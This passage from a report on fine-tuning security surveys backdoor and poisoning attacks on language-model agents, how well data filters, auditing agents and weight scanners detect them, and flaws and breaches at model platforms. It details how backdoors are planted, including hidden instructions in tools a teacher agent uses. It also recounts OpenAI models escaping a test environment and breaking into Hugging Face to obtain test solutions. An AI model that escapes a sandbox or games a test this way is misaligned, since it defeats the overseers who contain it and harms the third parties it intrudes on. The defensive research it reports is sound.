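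Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not edit the training file. Many developers record a strong "teacher" agent working through tasks, then train a smaller, cheaper model on the recordings. The attacker controls only a tool or web page that the teacher uses, and hides instructions in it. When the teacher follows them, the recording of the bad action becomes part of the training data. In the retail test, 200 such recordings gave the attack a success rate of 100%. In the browsing test, 1,242 recordings, or 2.3% of the data, gave a rate of 92%.

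Some of that success did not depend on the poisoned training, because the trigger in this test was the hidden instruction itself, and agents sometimes obey such instructions without any tampering. The smaller model already did so in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of browsing tasks before the poisoned training, which made it obey almost every time.

### Tampering by the supplier

A supplier can put the backdoor in a model before the customer fine-tunes it. To test this, Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned models, with planted examples at rates of 25% or 50%, and then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting customer would. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-use test and every time in the browsing test. The clean training made the agents better at ordinary tasks, so a customer would have seen only an improvement.

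Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, raised a more lightly poisoned agent's success on ordinary tasks from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished its task, so leaking the customer's information along the way did not reduce it.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Northeastern University and Microsoft that shares three authors with the post, measures an attack of this kind in detail.

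Syros and colleagues tampered with Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough for people to run on their own computers. They used planted training examples to teach the models to take one of three harmful actions on cue: deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands or opening the computer to an attacker. The attack worked at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in training. On five open-source software projects that the models hadn't trained on, it worked 33% to 63% of the time when the planted examples were equal to a quarter of the clean data, and 84% to 95% of the time when they were equal to half.

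With about 2,400 clean recordings, those rates mean roughly 600 and 1,200 planted ones, far more than the 50 to 90 that changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's language. Syros and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned examples aren't enough for a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent. The wording of the planted examples also mattered, since success on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less when the researchers left out one element. They varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data either.

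The tampering also made the models worse at their normal work, so the researchers used a short round of reinforcement learning to try to repair them. The 4-billion-weight model then scored 35.6% on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 31.0% for the untampered version, but did slightly worse than that version on a test of fixing real software faults. The larger model recovered less, scoring 47.3% on the software test compared with 54.3% before the tampering, mainly because it ran out of time more often. A customer who compared the two versions might notice that gap, though slowness alone wouldn't suggest a backdoor.

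Another Microsoft attack, called Lazarus, requires no training data. It edits a model's neurons, small units that each compute a number from their inputs and weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent against its user. The researchers chose neurons that were almost always inactive, so the edits had little effect on ordinary work. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which editing ten neurons was enough to do this in a model with 8 billion weights. The agent worked normally on a faulty server for three turns, then met the trigger and tried to download and run an outside program.

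The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development system or storage service could provide that access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Comparing the stored weights with the originals can reveal the change.

A supplier can also tamper with a base model to steal data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the supplier of an open-weight model can later recover examples from a team's private training file. Before release, the supplier trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating prompts it was trained on. After the team fine-tunes the model and puts it online, the supplier questions it like any other user. For the support team, those prompts are customers'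 messages, with whatever names, addresses and complaints they contain. Keeping the tuned weights secret would not prevent this theft, because the supplier needs only the model's answers.

### Attacks that fail or fade

High success rates in one experiment often don't carry over to another. In the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, some attacks failed on newer or smaller models. Boisvert and colleagues found that, with the same 200 planted recordings, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

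Paxton-Fear likewise found larger models easier to compromise. But size made no clear difference in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, or between the two models in Kerkoporta, so a team can't rely on a small model for protection. The team would also give up quality, since the 3-billion-weight agent completed fewer ordinary retail tasks than the others.

A backdoor can also become less reliable when the surrounding software changes, and the attacker can't choose which program the victim will use. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoor on recordings from Claude Code, a program that connects a model to a user's files and tools. On one set of tests, the two models carried out the attack 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, but only 37% and 63% of the time in Codex, which passes commands to the computer in a different form.

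The danger of a backdoor also depends on its hidden action. The most dangerous backdoors in these experiments let the agent finish its task. When Boisvert and colleagues used a backdoor to send a browsing agent to the attacker's website instead of making it leak data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Users would probably notice an agent that keeps going to the wrong website.

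The results conflict most on whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted survived thousands of clean examples. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour, and a customer can write such examples only after learning what that behaviour is. Boisvert and colleagues also used much more poisoned data. A team that suspects its base model has a backdoor would do better to replace the model than to rely on training with its own tickets to remove it.

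### Who could have this access

The experiments are most realistic for teams that train on other people's examples or download models tuned by strangers. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, ServiceNow's account of the work by Boisvert and colleagues, suggests that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The table compares the access each attack requires.

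| Experiment | Planted examples | What the attacker controlled | Who might have that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 documents | Part of the base model's training text | Someone whose web pages a model maker collects |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo language test | 50 to 90 | Complete examples in the customer's file | A contractor, or a contributor to a public dataset |
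| Karlsen and Eilertsen | About 100 | Examples and their labels | A labeller, or the publisher of a tuned model |
| Boisvert and colleagues, teacher agent | 200 or 1,242 | A tool or web page | The owner of that tool or page |
| Paxton-Fear | 10 | The whole training run | The publisher of a tuned model |
| Syros and colleagues | Roughly 600 or 1,200 | The whole training run | The publisher of a tuned model |
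| Microsoft's Lazarus | None | The stored weights | An intruder, or the model's supplier |

A contractor is the most plausible attacker for the support team. If an outsourced night shift wrote several thousand of the 10,000 replies, one disgruntled agent could alter 100 of them over a few weeks without breaking into anything. A respondent told Grosse and colleagues about sabotage by labellers, who had the same kind of access. Souly and colleagues also name outside contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning web text.

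An ordinary customer is in a weaker position, because they would have to provoke staff into writing the answers that the attack needs. But if the support team has an AI model draft or polish replies before training, the experiment with the teacher agent suggests that a customer could get around this by hiding instructions for that model in a ticket, without any extra access. Boisvert and colleagues hid their instructions in tools and web pages, so their success rates don't apply directly to tickets.

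The supplier attacks are a larger risk for a team that searches a public site for a version somebody has already tuned for customer service than for one that picks a well-known model from a platform's menu. To tamper with the well-known model, an attacker would first have to compromise its maker or the platform. With the tuned version, the attacker only has to publish it and wait, and it may do better on ordinary tests than the original. Training one is also inexpensive. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors with a single graphics processor and used four for the repair.

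There is much less evidence that attackers use these techniques than that the techniques work in the laboratory. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it published the technique. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research justified preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That is a fair criticism of the name "sleeper agent", but the lack of evidence is a weak reason to ignore the problem, because a backdoor that works as intended leaves few signs to report.

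Finally, an attacker has to enter the trigger into the finished model's input, a step that most of the researchers performed themselves. This is easy with a public support assistant, because anyone can type an order code into the chat. With the law firm's contract sorter, the attacker would need to get the trigger into a contract that the staff upload. The harm also depends on the model's permissions. If an assistant can only draft a reply offering a refund, a support worker may catch the error before sending it, but an assistant connected to the payment system can issue the refund itself.

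## Tests of whether data checks catch bad examples

The same data check can catch every planted example in one experiment and almost none in another. Teams also have to weigh a check's detection rate, the share of bad examples it flags, against its false-positive rate, the share of good examples it flags. Suppose 20 of the support team's 10,000 tickets are bad. A check with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 good tickets, so even if it caught all 20 bad ones, somebody would have to read about 25 good tickets for every bad one.

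### Rules, duplicates and outliers

A schema test finds every line that breaks a written rule, and it costs almost nothing to run. The platforms' format checks are schema tests, and the support team could add rules from its own knowledge. A search for "30 days" would find most replies that quote the old returns policy, and a search for 16-digit numbers would find most card numbers. Both searches would produce some false alarms, since a reply may mention a 30-day warranty and a tracking number may have 16 digits.

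Duplicate detection looks for lines that are identical or share long runs of words. It would catch a planted reply pasted 20 times, but it would also flag many genuine tickets, because support staff often paste standard replies.

Outlier detectors convert each example into numbers and flag those farthest from the rest. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, researchers tried several on training data in which about 2% of the records were planted. Most configurations found none of them, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines P, the share of flags that are right, with R, the share of bad records found:

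F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that found 38 of 100 planted records and raised 62 false alarms would score about the same.

Other filters flag text that a model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports tests of two such filters on three datasets, with the false-positive rate held to 5%. Both found few of the planted examples, which were more predictable than the clean ones. One filter ranked examples by their loss after two epochs of training on the tampered data. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random bad example as more suspicious than a random good one, was 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so this filter ranked the examples almost exactly backwards. Reversing the ranking would have worked here, but a team can't know in advance whether to reverse it.

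The engineer who told Gopinath and colleagues about searching for mislabelled driving data also looked for examples with high loss. This check may work better for honest mistakes than for planted examples, because a one-off mistake contradicts the rest of the file, while planted examples are consistent with one another.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method, which removes examples containing words that are unusually frequent compared with a trusted dataset. It caught every planted example in a test set with a conventional backdoor, triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick". It also wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples in a clean dataset. The support team would do better to compare its file with older tickets than with general text, which would make its ordinary product names look unusually frequent.

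Many files contain no planted examples, and a filter can only do harm there. *GradSentry* (2026) presents a filter that examines how each training example would change the model's weights. On three question-answering datasets with no planted examples, the filter kept more than 99% of the data. Two rival filters wrongly removed far more on several datasets.

### Classifiers and language models as reviewers

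Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over the training files for eight attacks, and it flagged nothing in most of the files. Two files reused material from HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers, and the classifier flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer. In one of these two files, 1% of the examples were planted, and the classifier flagged none of them. One passage it did flag only discussed why people fear death. The researchers had picked attacks whose examples look harmless individually, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier finds openly harmful text.

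Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested several filters that score examples for quality and keep the best. The filters often gave openly harmful examples low scores and removed them, although some survived even aggressive filtering. In one test, the filter removed good data faster than bad, so the share of harmful examples rose. Bad examples that looked harmless scored about as well as ordinary data.

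A language model can review examples for meaning as well as for forbidden subjects. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and then remove every example that matched one. The model also caught all the "BadMagick" examples, but it wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, the support team would have about 780 good tickets to reread, which would take six and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

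The reviewer did much better when the researchers told it exactly what to look for, finding every bad example in two other tampered datasets and wrongly flagging at most 0.07% of the good ones. Defenders rarely know the attack in advance, but the support team knows its own returns policy and could give it to the model and ask for every reply that contradicts it. Draganov and colleagues did not test this, but it should be easier than looking for an unknown attack.

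Attackers can make examples that pass both quality and content filters. In one collection of such examples, checking word counts caught less than 6%, and so did a reviewer.

### Reading a random sample

If 20 of 10,000 lines are bad, each random line has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. The probability that 200 lines include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

The reading would take an hour and 40 minutes, and two times out of three the team would miss all 20 bad lines. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to read about 1,500 lines, which would take twelve and a half hours.

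An automatic detector can tell the reader where to look. Take an illustrative one that catches 60% of bad lines at a 1% false-positive rate:

- bad lines flagged: 0.60 × 20 = 12
- good lines flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

The detector flags about 112 lines and misses eight bad ones. Only about one flag in nine is correct, but a person can read all 112 lines in under an hour and find 12 bad ones. A random sample of 200 lines would contain 0.4 bad lines on average.

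The 60% figure depends on each bad line being caught or missed independently, which is realistic for scattered mistakes but not for an attack. Planted lines tend to resemble one another, so a detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, as the word counts did. But one catch can be enough, because a reader who notices one refund with an odd order code can search the file for that code and find the rest.

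The calculations also assume that the reader recognises a bad line. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong with the examples they had tampered with, but did not formally test whether other readers would notice the tampering.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

A team that can't find the bad lines may still see their effect by giving the base and tuned models the same prompts and comparing the outputs. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used this approach to find models that had learned to insert chosen content into one kind of task, such as a particular name in every short dialogue. These models had no trigger phrase because the task itself set off the behaviour.

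Their method first runs both models on prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token. If these are p for the tuned model and q for the base model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

D is 0 when the models agree and about 0.69 when they have no possible next token in common. If the base model gives "our" a probability of 90% and a rival shop's name 10%, and the tuned model reverses those probabilities, D is about 0.37.

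Harmless training also changes a model, so a high D doesn't prove tampering. The method therefore takes the three tasks with the highest average D and samples answers from both models. It raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

Sun and colleagues tested a method for detecting attacks on 216 poisoned models from two families. In the main experiments, each model's training data had 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 planted ones. The method detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones and raised few false alarms on clean models. Access to the models' internals did not improve the search for the affected task.

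It would probably miss the support team's planted refunds, because none of its prompts would contain the order code. It might also flag the shop's standard sign-off, which only the tuned model has learned, though a support worker would recognise the sign-off at once.

Egler and colleagues combined the comparison with a search of the training data. Their auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had tools to read single lines, have another model summarise the whole file in chunks, question both models and run a test of 330 harmful requests. Many tampered models look safe until a request takes a particular form, and the training file can reveal that form. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples, used it to ask the tuned model a dangerous question and got a harmful answer.

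The researchers had the agent audit eight tampered models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. In each audit, the agent gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the audits of harmless models exceeded it.

| What the agent could use | Detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard safety test | 19.4% |
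| Single lines of the training file | 23.1% |
| Training lines and questions | 20.3% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The test used only five harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, so the higher figure depends heavily on a single audit. A second agent that reviewed ten audits and investigated further gave steadier results, detecting 49.4% with no false alarms while using only training lines and questions. Some false alarms were partly justified. For instance, a model tuned on harmless Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

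The version of the simple audit with training lines and questions cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. A single run of this version caught only a fifth of the attacks.

Asking a model about itself produced mixed results. Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models with a hidden preference and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of those models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Petri, a program in which one model questions another, hardly distinguished the models with a hidden preference from the clean one. The direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

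Platforms can test tuned models before release, but these tests have similar gaps. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked a version of GPT-4o mini trained on politically slanted data, but GPT-4o learned a strong bias from the same kind of data. GPT-4o mini also learned some backdoor behaviour when 2% of its training data was poisoned.

### Scanning the finished model for backdoors

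A backdoor scanner tries to find the trigger without knowing what it is. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presented a Microsoft scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs of a real trigger:

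- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output differs sharply from the output without the string.
- The output becomes less varied, which the scanner measures as a fall in entropy, H = −Σ p log p. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, H drops almost to zero.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

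*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The scanner also found most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it as one defence among several.

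Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 of their models poisoned without a trigger phrase, and it flagged none. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to work out which situation triggered it. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

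Two papers from November 2026 describe other scanners. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reads a model's stored weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but the researchers then found ways to defeat every version of it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* correctly labelled three models as backdoored but called all five clean ones "suspicious". A customer who scanned only one model and got a "suspicious" result would not know whether to use it.

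### Defences that fail at another stage

In a 2026 benchmark covering the whole fine-tuning process, Li and colleagues paired five sets of attacks and defences from different stages. They found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked at another. For example, three methods that harden a model before fine-tuning did not help against a backdoor that an attacker later planted in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. The backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defence.

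Repairs after training were less predictable. One method removes weights that seem responsible for harmful behaviour. It cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% on one model, but raised it from 64% to 98% on another. The second model also complied with 88% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 4%. A gentler repair helped on four of five models, but it reduced the success rate of a backdoor hidden in a shared adapter by no more than about four percentage points.

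BEAT's detection results didn't carry over to a different kind of backdoor. BEAT, which checks incoming messages for triggers, had an average AUROC of 99.6% in its original paper. It relies on triggers changing how the model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested it on backdoors that instead changed how a model classified text, and it detected between 0% and 2% of the triggers at a 5% false-positive rate. Its AUROC in one of these tests was still 92.6%, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly all triggers at a tolerable false-positive rate.

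These experiments used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that a filter that worked on another team's training data, or a repair that worked on another team's model, will work on its own data or model.

### Filters for accidents, provenance for careful attackers

Filters are worth enforcing even though a skilled attacker can pass them. The support team's most likely problems are old policies, card numbers and badly exported tickets, none of which is deliberately disguised. In the experiments, simple checks also stopped careless attackers, such as one who used a made-up word as a trigger or planted openly harmful answers.

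An imperfect filter can also stop an attack by removing only some of the planted examples. A filter that caught 60% of 90 planted examples would leave 36, which might be too few, since the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo required at least 50 in the language test by Souly and colleagues.

False alarms are the main argument against enforcement and a good reason not to delete flagged lines automatically. At the reviewer's 7.8% false-positive rate, automatic deletion would remove hundreds of good tickets, including the unusual ones that the assistant most needs to learn from. It is better to block a job until somebody has looked at the flagged lines. This is workable at a 1% false-positive rate, but at 8% a busy team would soon start approving everything.

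Checking provenance matters more against a careful attacker because it doesn't depend on how an example reads. If somebody added 20 well-written lines to the spreadsheet, a comparison with the original help-desk export would find all 20. No filter in these experiments caught nearly all of the examples made to evade it.

The comparison can't catch bad replies that a contractor wrote in the help-desk system itself, but if the team found one, it could use the records to pull out everything the same person wrote. Li and colleagues recommend the same approach for downloaded adapters, with cryptographic signatures that let users verify where a file came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the tuned model.

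### What a team can run without the weights

The easiest checks need only the training file, and five support workers could do most of them now. The other checks need a programmer or access that a hosted service may not provide.

| Check | What it needs | Could the support team run it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and duplicate search | The training file | Yes, in a spreadsheet |
| Comparison with the help-desk export | The file and the original export | Yes, in a spreadsheet |
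| Word counts | The file and older, trusted tickets | Yes, with a short script |
| Content classifier or language model as reviewer | The file and an account with a provider | Yes, if it may share the tickets |
| Reading a sample | The file and somebody's time | Yes |
| Same questions to both models | Access to the base and tuned models | Yes |
| Auditing agent | The file and access to both models | With a programmer's help; the code is public |
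| Localize-and-Detect | Token probabilities from both models | Only with a specialist, and if the service supplies the probabilities |
| GradSentry and Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | No, if the service keeps them |

The team can ask a specialist to scan an open-weight base model before training and, if the platform allows downloads, the tuned model afterwards. The second scan matters because the team's own tickets could introduce a backdoor during training, after the first scan.

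## Security flaws and incidents at platforms and model hubs

A team can check every example in its training file and still end up with a tampered model if an intruder changes the file or the model afterward. Customers rely on the fine-tuning platform to prevent this, and also on model hubs, the sites where people publish models and datasets for others to download. Evidence of how well these services protect their customers comes from security researchers, who break into them with test accounts, and from the notices companies publish after real break-ins.

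A researcher's report shows what an attacker could have accessed, while a breach notice describes what an intruder did access, as far as the company could tell. Researchers and breached companies also have their own interests. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks, which did most of the research below, sell protection against the problems they find, and a company that has just been breached wants to reassure its customers.

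### Customers who share a machine

Platforms that host customers' models often run code that those customers supplied. Many model files use pickle, a Python data format that can also contain code, which runs when the file is loaded. If anyone can upload such a model, the platform is running strangers' code, often on machines that also serve other customers. It therefore has to keep each customer's code separate from the others', which is called tenant isolation.

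In 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz tested how well Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, isolated its customers from one another. They altered a copy of GPT-2 to run their commands and uploaded it as a private model. When they asked the platform for a prediction from the model, the commands ran. A common weakness in the cloud configuration then let the researchers take on the identity of the machine running the model, which gave them keys that an attacker could have used to reach other customers' private models.

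They found a second flaw in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Several customers' applications shared a store of packaged software, and the researchers could read and overwrite everything in it. An attacker could have changed what a customer's application did without logging in to that customer's account.

Wiz found a similar problem at Replicate, a platform that hosts models and lets customers fine-tune them. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers again uploaded their own model, this time to access a queue of requests from many customers. They diverted a request they had sent from a second account, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker who did this to the support team's assistant could have read customers' messages and rewritten the assistant's replies, even if the training file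 was flawless.

According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the attack needed two weaknesses. Replicate's internal traffic was unencrypted, and each customer's model shared a network with one of the company's trusted programs. The company knew that it should encrypt the traffic, but it postponed the work as less urgent because it didn't know about the shared network and believed that models couldn't access the traffic.

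### Tuned models on Google's Vertex AI

*ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes two flaws in Vertex AI, one of the managed services still open to customers who leave OpenAI. The Hacker News (2024) reported them in November. In the first, tuning jobs ran under an account with far more permissions than they needed, so anyone with permission to start a job could use it to read stored files and database tables in the same company project, including ones they had no right to see.

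For the second, the researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project, and it gave them access to all the other models there, including adapters from fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for those models but kept the adapters in storage that the malicious model could read. Unit 42 warned that stolen adapters could expose sensitive information from the tuning data, although a thief would also need the base model to run them. The attack didn't cross from one customer to another, so the victim would first have had to install the malicious model, perhaps after finding it on a public hub.

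A later flaw, described in *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), did expose one customer's models to another. When a customer uploaded a finished model through Google's Python library without choosing a storage location, the library built a name for the location from the customer's project identifier and region. An attacker could predict that name and register it first. The library checked that the location existed but not who owned it, so it would then send the model to the attacker's storage.

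Google's service collected the model about two and a half seconds later. In Hadad's test, an automatic program took 1.4 seconds to replace it with a malicious model, whose code ran when the customer deployed it. The attack worked only on customers who had not yet used the default storage location in that region, which probably included many newcomers. Checking every training example would not have revealed the swap, because it happened after training.

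### Model names that change owners

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, someone else can register the author's name and publish a different model under it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each platform, the researchers took over one abandoned name, uploaded a model that ran their commands and gained access to the machine that deployed it.

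Models that have moved to a new owner are harder to spot because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. A customer's software keeps working, so nobody has a reason to update it. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names somebody could take over.

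Choosing a base model from a platform's menu protects a team less than it appears to, because the menu may only point to a file on a public hub. A well-known model whose maker keeps an active account is still a safer choice. A team that downloads models itself can also request an exact version by its identifier, or keep its own copy, so that later changes under the same name don't affect the team.

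| Flaw | Evidence that anyone else exploited it | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, hosted models and Spaces (2024) | None reported | Resolved the flaws and adopted Wiz's monitoring tools |
| Replicate, shared network (2024) | Replicate looked and found none | Removed models' network privileges, then encrypted internal traffic |
| Vertex AI, tuning jobs and model theft (2024) | None reported | Google fixed both flaws |
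| Vertex AI and Azure, abandoned names (2025) | None reported | Google scans daily and blocks models whose authors have gone; no fix reported for Azure |
| Vertex AI, model uploads (2026) | None reported | Google made the storage names unpredictable and added an ownership check |

A lack of reported attacks is weak reassurance, because researchers who find a flaw can't see the operator's logs, and only the operator can find out whether someone else exploited it first.

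Replicate blocked the attack a little over two weeks after the first report, and less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it on how to do so. Google took 41 days to complete its two fixes for the upload flaw. Both fixes were in the library that customers install on their own computers, so a team that hasn't updated it since April 2026 may still have the flaw.

### Stolen keys and a break-in by AI agents

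Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that the intruder had reached some customers' "secrets", the passwords and keys that a hosted application uses to connect to other services. OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024) dates the incident to 31 May 2024, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports that the number of affected users was unconfirmed.

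The company cancelled the Hugging Face keys among the exposed secrets and emailed their owners. According to SC Media, it also abolished keys shared across an organisation, which had made it hard to trace who had done what, and planned to replace broad read and write keys with narrower ones. A thief with a read key can copy private training data, and one with a write key can replace the data while appearing to be its owner.

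In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test they were taking (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could attack software, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped from the test environment and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions before breaking in.

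Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that agents got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in this process to run commands on a server. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A malicious dataset can therefore compromise the computer that reads it before any model trains on it, and checking the examples for quality or harmful content would not reveal this.

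*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the timeline that Hugging Face published later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They reached an internal database, a small number of code repositories and a secret that contained 136 keys, and gained permission to change things as well as read them. Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 other operations against its stores of keys.

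The effect on customers was small relative to this access. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. They also read some search records. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean.

The number was probably low because of the agents' aims as well as the defences. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test solutions, and a thief with the same access who wanted customer records would have looked for other datasets. Dubach also warns that the absence of altered software doesn't prove the agents couldn't have altered any. Customers who had kept hashes of their datasets and models could check for changes themselves, while the rest had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

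Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed keys. It also changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

### Model files that run code

Pickle files can also endanger people who download models to their own computers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code that would run on any machine that loaded them.

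Security researchers may have made some such files as tests. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a group of flagged models, about a fifth of which opened a connection that could let an outsider control the user's computer. One of them, called goober2, and many of the others appeared to come from a South Korean research network.

In its 2024 response to Wiz, Hugging Face said it had not banned pickle because many people still used the format, often for low-risk work. Instead, the company chose to scan the files, label dangerous ones and promote a safer format called safetensors. Wiz pointed out that the platform would still run a model after flagging it as dangerous, so users could ignore the label. Safetensors removes the risk of code running when a model is loaded, but the model's weights can still contain a backdoor.

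In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, in 5,040 projects. The flags covered files that run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model runs. They did not cover backdoors learned from poisoned examples, so the study provides little evidence about how common such backdoors are.

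Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to make 419 new ones, 43 of which were also flagged. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 tuned versions. Developers had switched only four of the 24 to safetensors. The others don't necessarily contain the original's malicious code, because saving a tuned model creates a new file. But a developer who loaded the original to tune it may already have run that code.

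Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how 817 projects used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted from the code included a check of where a model came from. Some developers had switched on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code. This evidence is more direct than that from the surveys because it comes from developers' code rather than their recollections.

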